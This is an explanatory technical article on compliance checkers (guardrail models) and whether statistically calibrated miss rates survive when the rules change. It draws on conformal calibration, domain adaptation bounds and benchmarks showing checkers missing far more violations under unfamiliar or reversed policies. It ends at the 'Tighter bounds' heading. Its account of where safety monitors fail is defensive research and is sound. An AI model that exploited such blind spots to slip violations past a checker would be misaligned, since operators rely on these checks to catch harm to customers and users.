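# Can safety guarantees learned on one set of rules transfer to novel rules?

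## What does an error guarantee for a compliance checker promise, and what makes a rule new?

A compliance checker, which engineers often call a guardrail, is a model that decides whether a case breaks a rule. The case may be a chat message, an image, or an action that an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks on someone's behalf) is about to take. Social platforms use checkers to moderate posts, security teams use them to sort email, and companies place them between a chatbot and its customers. Before relying on a checker, its operator usually measures how often it errs on cases that people have already judged, and can attach a statistical guarantee to the result. The checker may later have to apply a rule that was not part of that measurement, for example because a regulator issues new guidance or the company enters another country. Whether the guarantee still holds depends on what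 it covered and how the rule is new.

Recent systems are designed for rules that change routinely. *Jev-Guard* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) describes a checker for agent actions built around an editable tree of policies, with branches for content moderation, cybersecurity, privacy and legal compliance. *OpenGuardrails* (2025) describes a platform on which a financial institution can focus on data leakage and fraudulent advice while a creative-writing site turns off the filter for political content. In *Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance* (2025), the case is a trajectory, the full sequence of steps an agent took, and the checker gives a verdict on each pair of policy and trajectory.

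Suppose a bank uses a chatbot to answer customers' questions about accounts, cards and savings. One of the bank's rules forbids the chatbot from recommending a named investment product. A checker inspects every draft reply before the customer sees it.

### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of error

The checker gives each reply a violation score, for example between 0 and 1, and flags the reply when the score reaches a threshold. Its miss rate is the share of real violations that it fails to flag, and its false alarm rate is the share of compliant replies that it flags. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but adds false alarms, so either rate means little without the other. *Poly-Guard* (2025) reports both rates on requests that test the rules of FINRA, the body that oversees US brokerage firms. Llama Guard 1, an early checker from Meta, raised almost no false alarms but missed 96% of the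 violations. Its successor, Llama Guard 2, missed 19% but flagged 79% of the compliant requests.

A threshold is useful only if the scores are spread out. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) examined a checker that writes out its reasoning before the verdict, and found that 99.8% of its scores were at zero or one. When false alarms were limited to one per hundred compliant cases, the checker kept only about a tenth of its recall (the share of violations it catches).

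### Setting the threshold by split conformal calibration

Calibration means using labelled cases to set the threshold so that a chosen error rate stays below a stated level. Split conformal calibration does this without assuming anything about how the checker works. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) proves the general result, and the proof for the bank's miss rate takes a few steps.

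The bank first freezes the checker: no further training and no changes to its prompt. Reviewers then collect 499 past replies that break the rule and that played no part in the checker's training. The checker scores all 499, and the bank sorts the scores and puts the threshold at the 25th lowest. Now a new violation arrives. Together with the 499 it makes 500 scores, and if nothing sets the new one apart from the rest, it is equally likely to hold any of the 500 ranks. The checker misses it only when its score falls below the threshold, which means that it ranks among the 25 lowest of the 500. The chance of that is 25/500, or 5%. (Ties can only lower this figure, because the checker flags a reply whose score equals the threshold.)

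In general, with n labelled violations and a target α, the bank sets the threshold at the k-th lowest score, where k is α(n + 1) rounded down. The probability of a miss is then at most k/(n + 1). For a 5% target and fewer than 19 violations, k is zero, and the bank can keep the guarantee only by flagging everything. Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, used essentially the same construction for warnings to drivers, with unsafe situations in place of violations. They also proved that a system that works from the ranking of T unsafe examples and guarantees a miss rate of ε cannot have a false alarm rate below 1 − (T + 1)ε. With nine examples and a 5% target, that means false alarms on at least half of all safe cases. Most of their experiments needed only about 50 unsafe examples. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing*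 (2025) applies the method to an alert for test pilots, again with a miss rate that the user specifies.

The condition that nothing sets the new violation apart is called exchangeability. Data are exchangeable when their joint probability is the same in any order, so the next item is like one picked at random from the set. Independent draws from one source are exchangeable, and so are draws without replacement from a fixed pool.

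The guarantee holds even if the checker is poor. If the checker gives low scores to many violations, the threshold drops and the false alarm rate rises. Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) show the same trade-off in reverse in *ConformalGuard*. They calibrated email classifiers on 2,000 legitimate messages, with a target of at most 1% false alarms. For Claude Sonnet 4, a threshold tuned on ordinary validation data produced 4.0% false alarms on the test set. The conformal threshold reduced this to 0.8%, but the share of phishing and spam caught fell from 93.8% to 87.5%. GPT-4o returned only ten distinct scores. Its false alarm rate was 0.1%, far below the target, but it missed 44% of the unwanted mail, and Bista and colleagues would reject it for this use.

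The bank's 5% is an average over all kinds of violation, weighted by how often each occurs. If one violation in ten concerns pensions, the checker could miss half of the pension violations and none of the others, and still meet the guarantee exactly. The bank can fix this by calibrating pension replies separately, on labelled pension violations, and Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that such a group-by-group guarantee holds. They also prove that when cases vary continuously, a method that guaranteed the error level for every possible individual case, whatever the data looked like, would have to give answers too vague to use.

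The miss rate already applies to a single group, because it is measured only on violations. A guarantee on it therefore still holds if violations become more common or rarer but otherwise look the same.

The average also covers the calibration sets that the bank might have drawn. For independent draws without ties, the textbook formula implies that the long-run miss rate after calibration on 499 violations has a mean of 5% and a standard deviation of about one percentage point, so a rate of 6% would not be unusual. Misses can also cluster. Luo and colleagues point out that this hardly matters to a single driver, who will rarely face two dangerous situations, but that it may matter to a company with a large fleet. The bank is like the fleet company, because a phrasing that the checker misses once may get through a thousand times in a week.

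Exchangeability can fail even when the rule stays the same. Bista and colleagues calibrated BERT, an older and smaller language model, on legitimate mail from the Enron collection and tested it on legitimate mail from the SpamAssassin collection. The false alarm rate was 2.1%, against a target of 1%. That is about 17 of 801 emails where the target allowed 8, so the evidence is weak, and Claude Sonnet 4 stayed within the target whichever collection was used for calibration. Only the source of the mail changed in this test, whereas a new rule changes what counts as a violation.

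### Moved boundaries, new subjects, new logic

The old rules are the ones the bank used for training and calibration, and the new rule is the one the checker must apply now. The new rule could differ from the old ones in several ways.

A new rule could move the boundary of an old one. For example, the old rule might forbid recommending a named product, and the new version might also forbid recommending a kind of product. Customers ask the same questions and the assistant drafts the same replies, but "With ten years to go, a share fund usually beats a savings account" was compliant and is now a violation. A policy flip is a pair like this, in which the case is the same but the correct decision changes because the rule does. In *PolicyShiftGuard*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) built a test for image checkers from such flips. One of their medical policies permits nudity in medical or educational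 contexts, while a strict family-safe policy blocks it everywhere. Of the 265 images in the test, 262 appear with both verdicts.

The new rule could instead cover a new subject. Suppose the bank forbids the assistant to reveal whether another person holds an account. This rule concerns privacy, not investments, so none of the 499 calibration violations resembles a breach of it.

The bank could also keep a rule's subject and change its logical form. For example, the assistant might be allowed to recommend a named product if the customer has passed a suitability test, unless the sum exceeds €50,000. A rule that protects vulnerable customers could override both clauses. The words are familiar, but the verdict would then depend on an exception, a numerical threshold and an order of precedence. In *SafePyramid*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) wrote policies of this sort for chatbot conversations.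 Their exception rules can waive what would otherwise be a violation, and their conditional rules can turn a compliant conversation into a violation. At the hardest level, they rewrote the policies in an invented vocabulary so that a checker could not rely on familiar safety categories. Even the best model did worse at each harder level.

Real revisions often combine these changes. A new privacy law brings new subject matter and its own exceptions, and the first amendment to it will move a boundary.

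### Labelling shift or covariate shift

How a new rule affects the guarantee depends on what the checker receives. A fixed-rule checker receives only the case, because it learned the rule in training. Meta's Llama Guard series is the usual example. A rule-reading checker receives the text of the rule along with the case. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (OpenAI, 2025) describes two such models, which interpret a policy that the developer supplies at the time of use.

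Statisticians have a vocabulary for the difference. Kouw and Loog (2018), in *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning*, start from the joint probability of an input x and its label y, and split it in two:

p(x, y) = p(y | x) · p(x)

In covariate shift, p(x) changes: some inputs become more frequent and others rarer, while the correct label of each input stays the same. In labelling shift, which Kouw and Loog call concept shift, p(y | x) changes, so that the same input now has a different correct label. Their example is a medical prognosis in which "complications" comes to include more conditions than it did in the training data. (A change in the mere proportion of violations is something else again. They call it prior shift, and other writers, confusingly, call it label shift.)

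For a fixed-rule checker, the input x is only the reply. The bank's wider ban changes the correct label of the share-fund reply but not the reply itself, so this is labelling shift. The checker gives that reply the same score under both rules, so at any fixed threshold it makes the same decision. For every policy flip, its decision must be wrong under one of the two rules.

If half of all violations under the wider ban are recommendations of a kind of product that the checker has learned to always pass, it misses all of those and 5% of the rest, or 52.5% overall, even though the model, threshold and replies are unchanged. Kouw and Loog conclude that adapting to this kind of shift is impossible without labelled data from the new situation. Unlabelled replies provide information only about p(x), which has not changed.

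A rule-reading checker takes a pair as input, the rule r and the reply x. The old ban with the share-fund reply is one input and the wider ban with the same reply is another, so the two can have different labels. Song and colleagues, writing about images, describe acceptability as a relation between the case and the policy in force. If there is one true relation "this case breaks this rule", then every pair has a fixed correct label and a new rule changes only which pairs turn up, which is covariate shift. This reading is much more hopeful, because a checker that had learned the relation well from many rules could be right about a rule it was not trained on.

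It is not yet a guarantee. The 499 calibration pairs all contain old rules and the next pair contains a new one, so the 500 pairs are not exchangeable. Duchi, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive Inference in Multi-environment Scenarios*, start from the same problem in data from several laboratories, instruments or other environments, where individual observations may not be exchangeable.

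The hopeful reading also depends on there being one true relation, which Song and colleagues secure by construction. Three models record facts about each image, such as whether it contains a real weapon or has a medical context, and a majority vote settles disagreements. A small program then computes the verdict from the facts and the policy, so only one answer is possible. But people who judged the examples without seeing the computed verdicts matched them in only 88% of cases in one part of the test and 90% in the other. Some of that gap is probably human error or wrongly recorded facts, but some of it may be a real difference between how people read the policy and how it was coded.

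Two compliance offices at a bank may interpret "treat customers fairly" differently and so give the same pair of rule and reply different labels. Moving the checker from one office to the other is then labelling shift again, even though the text of the rule hasn't changed. The bank can write each office's interpretation into the rule, which helps to the extent that people can put the interpretation into words.

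The checker also has to use the text of the rule. According to *LPG* (2026), checkers that reason freely before giving a verdict tend to use the policy only superficially and rely instead on what they learned about safety in training. A checker that ignored the rule entirely would give the share-fund reply the same score whatever the bank had written. It would in effect be a fixed-rule checker, and could miss 52.5% of violations in the same way.

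## How do today's checkers perform on rules they were not trained on?

Researchers test whether a rule-reading checker uses the rule by giving it a policy that was absent from its training. *Domain Generalizable AI Guardrails with Augmented Policy Training* (Liu, Baldini and colleagues, 2026) did this with five checkers from Meta, Google and IBM. These checkers were general-purpose language models trained further on safety cases, so Liu and colleagues could compare each one with its general-purpose counterpart.

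Every model received the text of the policy in its prompt. Llama Guard normally checks a fixed set of rules, but its prompt has a field for hazard definitions, and Liu and colleagues put the new policy there. The familiar policy was the hazard list of MLCommons, an industry consortium, with headings such as violence, hate and privacy. The unfamiliar policy covered eight risks in financial services, including breaches of impartiality and disclosure of confidential information.

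| Model | F1, familiar policy | F1, financial policy | Miss rate, familiar | Miss rate, financial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-Guard-3-8B (checker) | 0.77 | 0.65 | 34% | 45% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (general) | 0.83 | 0.81 | 10% | 17% |
| ShieldGemma-2B (checker) | 0.84 | 0.65 | 18% | 52% |
| Gemma-2-2B-Instruct (general) | 0.82 | 0.81 | 8% | 28% |
| ShieldGemma-9B (checker) | 0.84 | 0.70 | 19% | 37% |
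| Gemma-2-9B-Instruct (general) | 0.84 | 0.80 | 10% | 21% |
| Granite-Guardian-8B (checker) | 0.85 | 0.83 | 10% | 26% |
| Granite-8B-Instruct (general) | 0.83 | 0.86 | 18% | 20% |
| Llama-Guard-3-1B (checker) | 0.73 | 0.58 | 33% | 42% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct (general) | 0.72 | 0.54 | 2% | 2% |

F1 combines recall R (one minus the miss rate) with precision P (the share of flags that are right):

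F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

A perfect checker has an F1 of 1, but F1 depends partly on how common violations are, because precision does. A checker that misses 20% of violations and flags 10% of compliant cases has an F1 of 0.84 if half of all cases are violations, 0.59 if a tenth are, and 0.14 if one in a hundred is. So when a checker's F1 drops between two datasets, the new rule may be only part of the reason. Comparing two models on the same dataset avoids this problem, which makes 0.65 against 0.81 on the financial policy the more trustworthy result.

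On the familiar policy, Llama-Guard-3-8B missed more violations than its general counterpart, but its flags were correct more often (precision of 0.93 against 0.77). On the financial policy, its precision was about the same as the general model's (0.80 against 0.79), and it still missed more violations (45% against 17%).

The gap varies between pairs. It is only 0.03 for IBM's Granite pair, and in the smallest pair the checker did better because the general model flagged almost everything. Liu and colleagues also ran a more controlled experiment, in which they trained Gemma-2-2B-Instruct on cases judged under the familiar policy and tested it before and after. Its F1 rose from 0.82 to 0.87 on the familiar policy but fell from 0.81 to 0.75 on the financial one, where its miss rate rose from 28% to 39%. The financial cases and their labels were the same both times, so the training itself caused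 this drop.

Liu and colleagues conclude that checkers miss the most violations when new rules are least like the training policy. Across the seven models in this comparison, the average miss rate was 57% for breaches of impartiality and 11% for material that could cause a bad headline on social media, which overlaps with familiar hazards. But resemblance in subject only weakly predicts the miss rate. Llama-Guard-3-8B missed 73% of inappropriate language and 47% of defamation, both close to familiar categories, but only 29% of financial misconduct. It also missed 32% of violations under an unfamiliar medical-ethics policy, compared with 36% on a second dataset built from the familiar hazard list.

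### The same image under different policies

*Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (Piao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) changed the rule but kept the cases fixed, whereas the financial test changed both. Its test, SafeEditBench, has 62 pairs of images. Each pair contains a harmful image and a copy in which an image editor replaced only the harmful detail, for example by turning a weapon into a camera. People labelled all the images under five policies. The most permissive policy allows everything, while under the strictest, which forbids even a kiss, 59% of the images are violations.

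These results also show that F1 can be misleading. GLM-4V-9B, a general model, flagged every image under the most permissive policy, where nothing is a violation. Its F1 was 0.15 under the second policy and 0.73 under the strictest. Flagging everything gives an F1 of 0.74 when 59% of cases are violations, so the model may have kept flagging nearly every image while its score rose fivefold.

Piao and colleagues then trained another general model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on one policy at a time. After ordinary training on the most permissive policy, it passed every image under that policy and had an F1 of zero under each of the other four. This is a clear case of a checker ignoring the text of the rule. Training on the strictest policy did less harm. Under the two most permissive policies, where the untrained model was already poor, accuracy fell from 47% to 41% (about eight images) under the first,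 and F1 fell from 0.21 to 0.19 under the second. Piao and colleagues describe these drops as severe.

PolicyShiftBench, the test that Song and colleagues built from policy flips, is larger and includes a score that a checker can't do well on by flagging everything. It contains 2,000 cases, half of them violations, and 28 policies. Each policy applies one of seven risk categories, such as nudity or privacy, to a setting such as a family app, a newsroom or a street map. The checker sees an image with seven policies, one per category, and must flag the image if it breaks any of them.

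Song and colleagues compute the paired score by grouping the cases that share an image and a risk category. Within each group, they take every pair of cases with opposite correct verdicts and count the pair only if the checker gets both right. The final score is the share of pairs counted in each group, averaged over groups. A checker that always gives the same verdict scores zero, and one that tosses a fair coin would average 25%. SafeGuard-VL-RL-7B, a checker from Piao and colleagues, had an F1 of 0.63 on the first half of the test but a paired score of 6%. It often recognised risky images but rarely changed its verdict when the policy changed.

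Song and colleagues also trained two checkers, PolicyShiftGuard-3B and PolicyShiftGuard-7B. Half of the test uses 16 policies the checkers were trained on, and the other half uses 12 policies held out of training. On the held-out policies, the 3B model's accuracy falls from 86.6% to 61.1%, and the 7B model's from 86.3% to 69.9%. Accuracy does not fall for two general models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3-Flash, but it falls from 61.1% to 53.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, so large, general models can also be less accurate on the held-out policies.

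These figures don't isolate the effect of a new rule, because the two halves share only 17 images and differ in subject matter. Nudity accounts for 386 of the 1,000 familiar cases and 66 of the held-out ones. The second column of figures in the table below, calculated from the published accuracies by category, shows what each model would have scored on the familiar policies if the categories had been as common there as in the held-out half.

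| Model | Familiar policies | Familiar, reweighted | Held-out policies | Held-out, without privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyShiftGuard-3B | 86.6% | 88.7% | 61.1% | 70.0% |
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 86.3% | 83.1% | 69.9% | 79.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 66.6% | 75.7% | 68.9% | 72.0% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 70.1% | 77.4% | 78.3% | 75.9% |

The last column leaves out privacy because a single privacy policy accounts for many of the errors. That policy is for a bank's identity-check page, where customers upload a passport or bank card, and it blocks every image that does not show such a document. Every privacy policy in the training data instead blocks images that do show one. On the 150 privacy cases in the held-out half, the 3B model was right 10.7% of the time and the 7B model 15.3%. Both did far worse than a coin toss, as one would expect if they kept applying the old rule. Gemini-3-Flash was right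 92% of the time.

With privacy excluded and the mix of categories matched, the 7B model loses only about two points on the held-out policies. Most of its overall drop comes from one rule that reverses an old one. The 3B model still loses about 18 points, much of it on brands and copyright, where its accuracy falls from 94.6% to 47.3% (though the familiar half has only 37 such cases). The paired score also falls more for the 3B model, from 79% to 51%, than for the 7B model, from 74% to 70%. The 7B model's drop is probably small because the held-out half has just one privacy policy, which leaves no privacy flips to count.

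Song and colleagues did not train either general model on the familiar policies, so these models help show whether the trained checkers do worse on the held-out cases because the rules are new or because the cases are harder. If the cases were harder, the general models should do worse on them too. Gemini-3-Flash does not, but GPT-5.4 loses about seven points once the mix of categories is matched, so its apparent improvement came from the difference in categories. Harder cases may therefore explain some of the trained checkers' drop, but for the 3B model the new rules look like the larger cause.

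Disputed labels can't explain the drop, because people's own judgments matched the computed verdicts slightly more often in the held-out half (90%) than in the familiar half (88%). Reviewers who saw the verdicts accepted 95% of them in both halves. Disagreement does make the top scores less meaningful, because the 3B model, at 86.6% on familiar policies, was about as accurate as a person.

### Company rules, web agents and long policies

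Many rules that companies want to enforce are not about safety in the usual sense. Air Canada, for example, had to honour refunds that its chatbot had offered by mistake. *DynaGuard* (Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues, 2025) introduces DynaBench, a test of such rules, including a ban on discounts and a 60-day limit on returns. It has 543 dialogues, with a median of ten rules per policy, and none of the rules appears in the training set.

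Checkers trained on safety did badly on DynaBench. Llama Guard 3 averaged an F1 of 0.72 on six safety tests but scored 0.13 on DynaBench, even though Hoover and colleagues had entered the policy as a custom hazard category. WildGuard, another safety checker, scored 0.21. GPT-4o-mini, a small general model from 2024, scored 0.70, and DynaGuard-8B, which Hoover and colleagues trained on 40,000 varied policies mixed with safety data, scored 0.73. DynaBench's labels seem sound, since human annotators agreed with 96% of those they checked, but they checked only 25 test dialogues.

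DynaBench may not measure transfer between safety rules. Zhang and colleagues object that many of its rules, such as "Never use emojis", are closer to ordinary instructions than to safety policy. On that view, Llama Guard 3 failed at a task it wasn't built for. The objection matters less to a bank, whose ban on naming investment products is also a company rule. Transfer was also better from company rules to safety rules than the reverse. When Hoover and colleagues trained a small general model only on DynaBench's company rules, its score on a safety test rose from 0.41 to 0.68. When they trained the same model only on safety data, its DynaBench score rose only from 0.27 to 0.33.

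The best evidence against large drops comes from web agents, which work by clicking through websites. *Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance* introduces PolicyGuardBench, a set of about 60,000 examples, each pairing a policy with a sequence of actions on one of five websites. The experimenters trained a checker on four sites and tested it on the fifth, repeating this for each site. Accuracy averaged 93.3% on the sites used in training and 90.8% on the one left out. The policies were specific to each site, so the test included new rules as well as new pages.

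However, these new rules were similar to the old ones. GPT-4o drafted all of them, mostly as single checkable constraints such as not clicking "Delete" without a confirmation step, and a single model produced most of the labels. When people re-labelled 287 pairs, they agreed with the original labels 89.8% of the time. A checker that matches such labels 93% of the time has probably also learned some of the labelling model's biases, which carry over to new sites. The small drop is encouraging for operators whose new rules follow the same template as the old ones, but it is little evidence of how a checker would perform on a rule that reverses an old one.

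The Llama Guard models did no better here than giving the same answer every time. Violations make up 42.4% of the pairs, so flagging everything gives an accuracy of 42.4% and an F1 of 0.60. Llama Guard 1, 3 and 4 all scored almost exactly that. Llama Guard 2 flagged almost nothing, which gave it the highest accuracy of the four (57.5%) but by far the lowest F1 (0.002).

SafePyramid, a test by Zhang and colleagues, requires a model to name every rule that a conversation breaks. It has 1,000 conversations, each paired with three policies of increasing difficulty. The policies average about 21 rules. GPT-5.5, the best of the 15 models tested, named exactly the right set of rules in 54.0% of cases when the rules were independent. It did so in 35.3% of cases when the rules had exceptions and conditions, and in 12.9% when the same policies were rewritten in fictional terms.

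Those percentages look worse than they are because one mistake among 21 rules makes the whole answer wrong. If errors on different rules were independent and policies equally long at each level, GPT-5.5 would be wrong on about 3% of individual rules at the first level, 5% at the second and just under 10% at the third, so the error rate per rule still roughly triples. The last step is the most informative because only the wording of the policy changes, while the conversation and the logical structure stay the same. A model that worked purely from the definitions it was given should lose little accuracy. But a policy written entirely in made-up terms is hard for any reader to follow, and Zhang and colleagues present it as a diagnostic tool, not as representative of real policies.

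OpenAI scored gpt-oss-safeguard, its pair of rule-reading checkers, in a similarly strict way. Each model receives several policies at once, and a case counts as correct only if the verdict is right under every policy. Both models got fewer than half of the cases right. Companies have released stronger general models since Zhang and colleagues published their results in June 2026, so the absolute scores in all these tests are probably out of date.

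### Whether a calibrated miss rate holds

Almost all of these studies report accuracy or F1, based on the checker's default verdicts. But the bank has set its threshold so that at most 5% of violations of the old rules get through, and it needs to know how many violations of the new rule get through at that threshold.

A checker's F1 can barely change on a new policy even when its miss rate rises sharply. In the comparison by Liu and colleagues, Gemma-2-2B-Instruct's miss rate rose from 8% on the familiar policy to 28% on the financial one. Its F1 only fell from 0.82 to 0.81, because its precision rose from 0.74 to 0.93. An operator who had promised a miss rate of 8% would have exceeded it by a factor of more than three. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's F1 also looked stable, but its miss rate rose from 10% to 17%.

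Differences between fields can be far larger. *Poly-Guard* reports recall for 19 checkers in eight fields, and the 8B version of Llama Guard 3 missed 30% of violations in cybersecurity and more than 90% in code generation. These rates are not calibrated either, because nobody had first set a threshold to meet a target, but they show that a miss rate measured in one field can be a poor predictor of the rate in another.

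Default verdicts also do not show why the misses increased. The checker may still score violations above compliant cases under the new rule, but with all its scores shifted downwards. A lower threshold would then bring the miss rate back to 5% with few extra false alarms. Or the checker may no longer distinguish violations from compliant cases, in which case any threshold that catches 95% of violations will also flag most compliant cases. Determining which explanation is right requires the scores, which *Poly-Guard* does not report, partly because several commercial checkers do not return them. *Poly-Guard* also notes that there is no clear evidence that the probabilities inside open models are calibrated. Split conformal calibration needs only the order of the scores, but a bank whose checker returns only "safe" or "unsafe" has no threshold to adjust.

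## What do domain adaptation bounds say about error under a new rule?

Domain adaptation is the part of learning theory that studies classifiers trained on labelled data in one setting and used in another. Its best-known result, from *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010), limits how far the error can rise. They were considering cases like a spam filter that learns from one group of users and then serves someone else. They expected people to largely agree on what counts as spam, so they concentrated on differences in the mail. Under a new compliance rule, by contrast, the bank's replies may stay the same while the correct verdicts change. The result covers both cases, but a different term determines the size of the bound in each.

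### The bound and its proof

Error here means overall error, the share of all cases that the checker gets wrong, with misses and false alarms counted together. The bound holds for every classifier in a chosen class, such as all the classifiers that one neural network could become with different weights:

new error ≤ old error + ½ · HΔH-divergence + λ

The HΔH-divergence measures how much a change in the inputs alters how often two classifiers in this class disagree. If two classifiers disagree on 2% of the old inputs and 9% of the new ones, the difference is 7 percentage points. The largest such difference for any pair in the class is half the HΔH-divergence, and it lies between 0 and 1. The divergence doesn't depend on labels, because it compares classifiers only with each other.

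The ideal joint error, λ, measures how well a single classifier can perform under both the old rule and the new one. It is the smallest total error that any classifier in the class achieves when its errors under the two rules are added.

For the proof, write old(a, b) for the share of old inputs on which a and b give different verdicts, and new(a, b) for the same share of new inputs. Let h be the checker, f the correct verdicts under the old rule, g the correct verdicts under the new rule, and k the classifier that achieves λ. Then:

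new(h, g) ≤ new(h, k) + new(k, g)

≤ old(h, k) + ½ · HΔH-divergence + new(k, g)

≤ old(h, f) + old(f, k) + ½ · HΔH-divergence + new(k, g)

The first line uses the triangle inequality, because where h and g differ, k must differ from one of them. The second line replaces new inputs with old ones, which adds at most half the divergence because h and k both belong to the class. The third line uses the triangle inequality again. The term old(h, f) is the old error, and old(f, k) + new(k, g) is λ, which gives the bound.

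By the definition of λ, no classifier in the class has old and new errors that add up to less than λ, so the new error is at least λ minus the old error. If λ is large, a checker that is very good at the old rule must therefore be bad at the new one. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a general account of deep learning theory, stresses that making the two sets of inputs look alike cannot help if the best shared classifier is bad.

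Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2009), in *Domain Adaptation*, extended the divergence to other ways of counting errors. Their discrepancy distance uses the average of any loss function, such as the gap between two violation scores, instead of how often two classifiers disagree. For plain verdicts, it equals half the HΔH-divergence. Their bound requires a symmetric loss, so an operator can't use it with a loss that counts each miss as ten false alarms.

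### The bank's wider ban

Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, replace λ with something easier to interpret, the disagreement between the two sets of correct verdicts:

new error ≤ old error + ½ · HΔH-divergence + min{old(f, g), new(f, g)}

For a fixed-rule checker this is the natural version, because the last term is just the share of cases whose correct verdict has changed.

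Suppose 10 of every 100 draft replies break the bank's old ban on recommending named products. The checker misses 1 of them and wrongly flags 2 compliant replies, so its error is 3%. The bank then widens the ban to cover 8 more replies in every 100. The replies stay the same, so the divergence is zero. The correct verdict changes on 8% of replies, so the bound on the checker's error under the new rule is 3% + 0 + 8% = 11%.

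Counting the errors directly shows what can happen within that limit. The checker's verdicts haven't changed, so its number of errors under the new rule depends only on whether the 2 replies it wrongly flagged are among the 8 the bank has now banned.

| Per 100 replies | Old rule | New rule, best case | New rule, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations | 10 | 18 | 18 |
| Missed violations | 1 | 7 | 9 |
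| False alarms | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Overall error | 3% | 7% | 11% |
| Miss rate | 10% | 39% | 50% |

The bound cannot be tightened, because the worst case reaches it. In that case the checker's overall error is only 11%, but it misses 9 of every 18 violations. A checker that made no mistakes under the old rule would still miss 8 of 18. Overall error is even less informative when violations are rare. If one reply in a hundred breaks the rule, a checker that passes every reply has an error of only 1%.

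The bank could instead apply the bound to violations alone, which makes the error the miss rate. The old inputs are the replies that break the old rule, and the new inputs are those that break the new one. The correct verdict is always "flag", so a classifier that flags everything makes no mistakes, and λ is zero for any class that contains it. The rule change now affects the divergence. Eight of every 18 violations are of a kind that didn't occur before, so half the divergence can be as large as 44 percentage points. The bound on the miss rate is therefore 10% + 44% = 54%, close to the true worst case of 50%. But to use this bound in practice, the bank needs a sample of replies that break the new rule, which it can't collect until someone has judged replies under that rule.

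Ben-David and colleagues' own version of the bound on overall error is at least 11% here. Any fixed-rule checker is wrong under one of the two rules on each of the 8 replies whose correct verdict changed, so λ cannot be below 8%. λ can be higher if no classifier in the class follows either rule exactly.

### A rule text that the checker has never seen

A checker that reads the rule has better prospects in theory, because the labelling term in the bound is zero if a single function gives the correct verdict for every pair of rule and reply. Zhao and colleagues conclude that when only the inputs change, low error on the old inputs and a close match between old and new inputs are enough for adaptation to succeed.

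But the inputs don't match, because every pair now contains the text of the wider ban and no pair in the old data does. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. The event "this pair contains the new text" had probability 0 and now has probability 1, so the distance is at its maximum of 1. If total variation distance replaces half the HΔH-divergence, the bound guarantees only that the bank's checker has an error of at most 103%. *f-Domain-Adversarial Learning* (Acuna, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes this form of the bound as very loose because it covers every measurable function of the inputs, not just the classifiers the operator might use.

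Restricting the class of classifiers can greatly reduce the measured distance between old and new inputs. *Beyond H-Divergence* (Shui, Chen and colleagues, 2020) uses an example in which each input is a number between 0 and 1. The old inputs are the even hundredths (0, 0.02, 0.04 and so on) and the new inputs are the odd ones. No input is in both sets, so the total variation distance is again 1. But if the class contains only classifiers that flag everything on one side of a threshold, two of them disagree only on inputs between their thresholds. The shares of old and new inputs in any such interval differ by less than 4 percentage points, so the distance measured with this class is small.

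A checker could benefit in the same way if it first reduced each pair to a few named facts, such as "the reply names a product" and "the rule forbids naming products", and decided from those facts alone. An unfamiliar text that produced a familiar combination of facts would not count as a change. *Concept-Based Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2025) proves a bound for classifiers that decide from named concepts. The bound has the same structure as Ben-David and colleagues' bound, plus a term for mistakes in recognising the concepts.

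The class can also be too small for Zhao and colleagues' bound to hold. Suppose it contains only "flag everything" and "pass everything". These two disagree on every input, old or new, so the divergence is zero however much the inputs change. With one true relation the labelling term is zero too, and the bound would imply that the new error is no higher than the old. But if a tenth of the old pairs are violations, "pass everything" has an error of 10% under the old rule and 18% under the wider ban. Zhao and colleagues state their theorem for any class of functions, but their proof applies the divergence to the correct verdicts, so the theorem needs a class that contains them. Ben-David and colleagues' bound still holds for the two-member class, because λ is large. When the class does contain the correct verdicts, λ is never larger than Zhao and colleagues' labelling term, so Ben-David and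 colleagues' bound is at least as tight.

So a useful class must be rich enough to contain the true relation, or something close to it, but too limited to contain checkers that treat the new text as a special case. A large neural network's class is rich enough, but it almost certainly also contains two checkers that agree on every old rule and give opposite verdicts whenever the text of the wider ban appears. That pair alone makes half the HΔH-divergence equal to 1, which brings the bound back to 103%.

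Song and colleagues' tests of image checkers come close to supplying a real example of such a pair. Their 3B checker was right on 87% of cases under familiar policies but only 11% under the policy that reversed an old privacy rule. If the same network could, with other training, be right on every case under both, the class contains two checkers that disagree on about 13% of the old cases and 89% of the new ones. Half the divergence would be at least the difference between those rates, 76 points.

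A rich class also makes the divergence harder to measure. *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with two heavily overlapping samples. Straight-line classifiers cannot tell them apart but curved ones can do so fairly well, so the divergence is low for the first class and high for the second. The full theorem of Ben-David and colleagues therefore adds an allowance for sampling error. This allowance grows with the class's VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. With a VC dimension of one million, which is small for a modern network, the bank would need about 670 million unlabelled pairs from each side before this allowance alone fell below 100%.

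Breitholtz and Johansson (2023) tested existing bounds on image classification in *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks*. All the bounds were vacuous, meaning they guaranteed nothing better than a trivial error rate, and the sampling allowances caused much of the looseness. The guarantees improved greatly with PAC-Bayes analysis, which bounds the average error over a distribution of networks rather than the error of every network in the class.

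An empty bound is not evidence that a checker will fail. On PolicyGuardBench, accuracy fell by less than three points on websites left out of training, where this bound would also have been empty. The bound has to hold for every classifier in the class, including those that no sensible training run would produce. Recent work tries to make the bound depend more on the classifier in use.

### Tighter bounds

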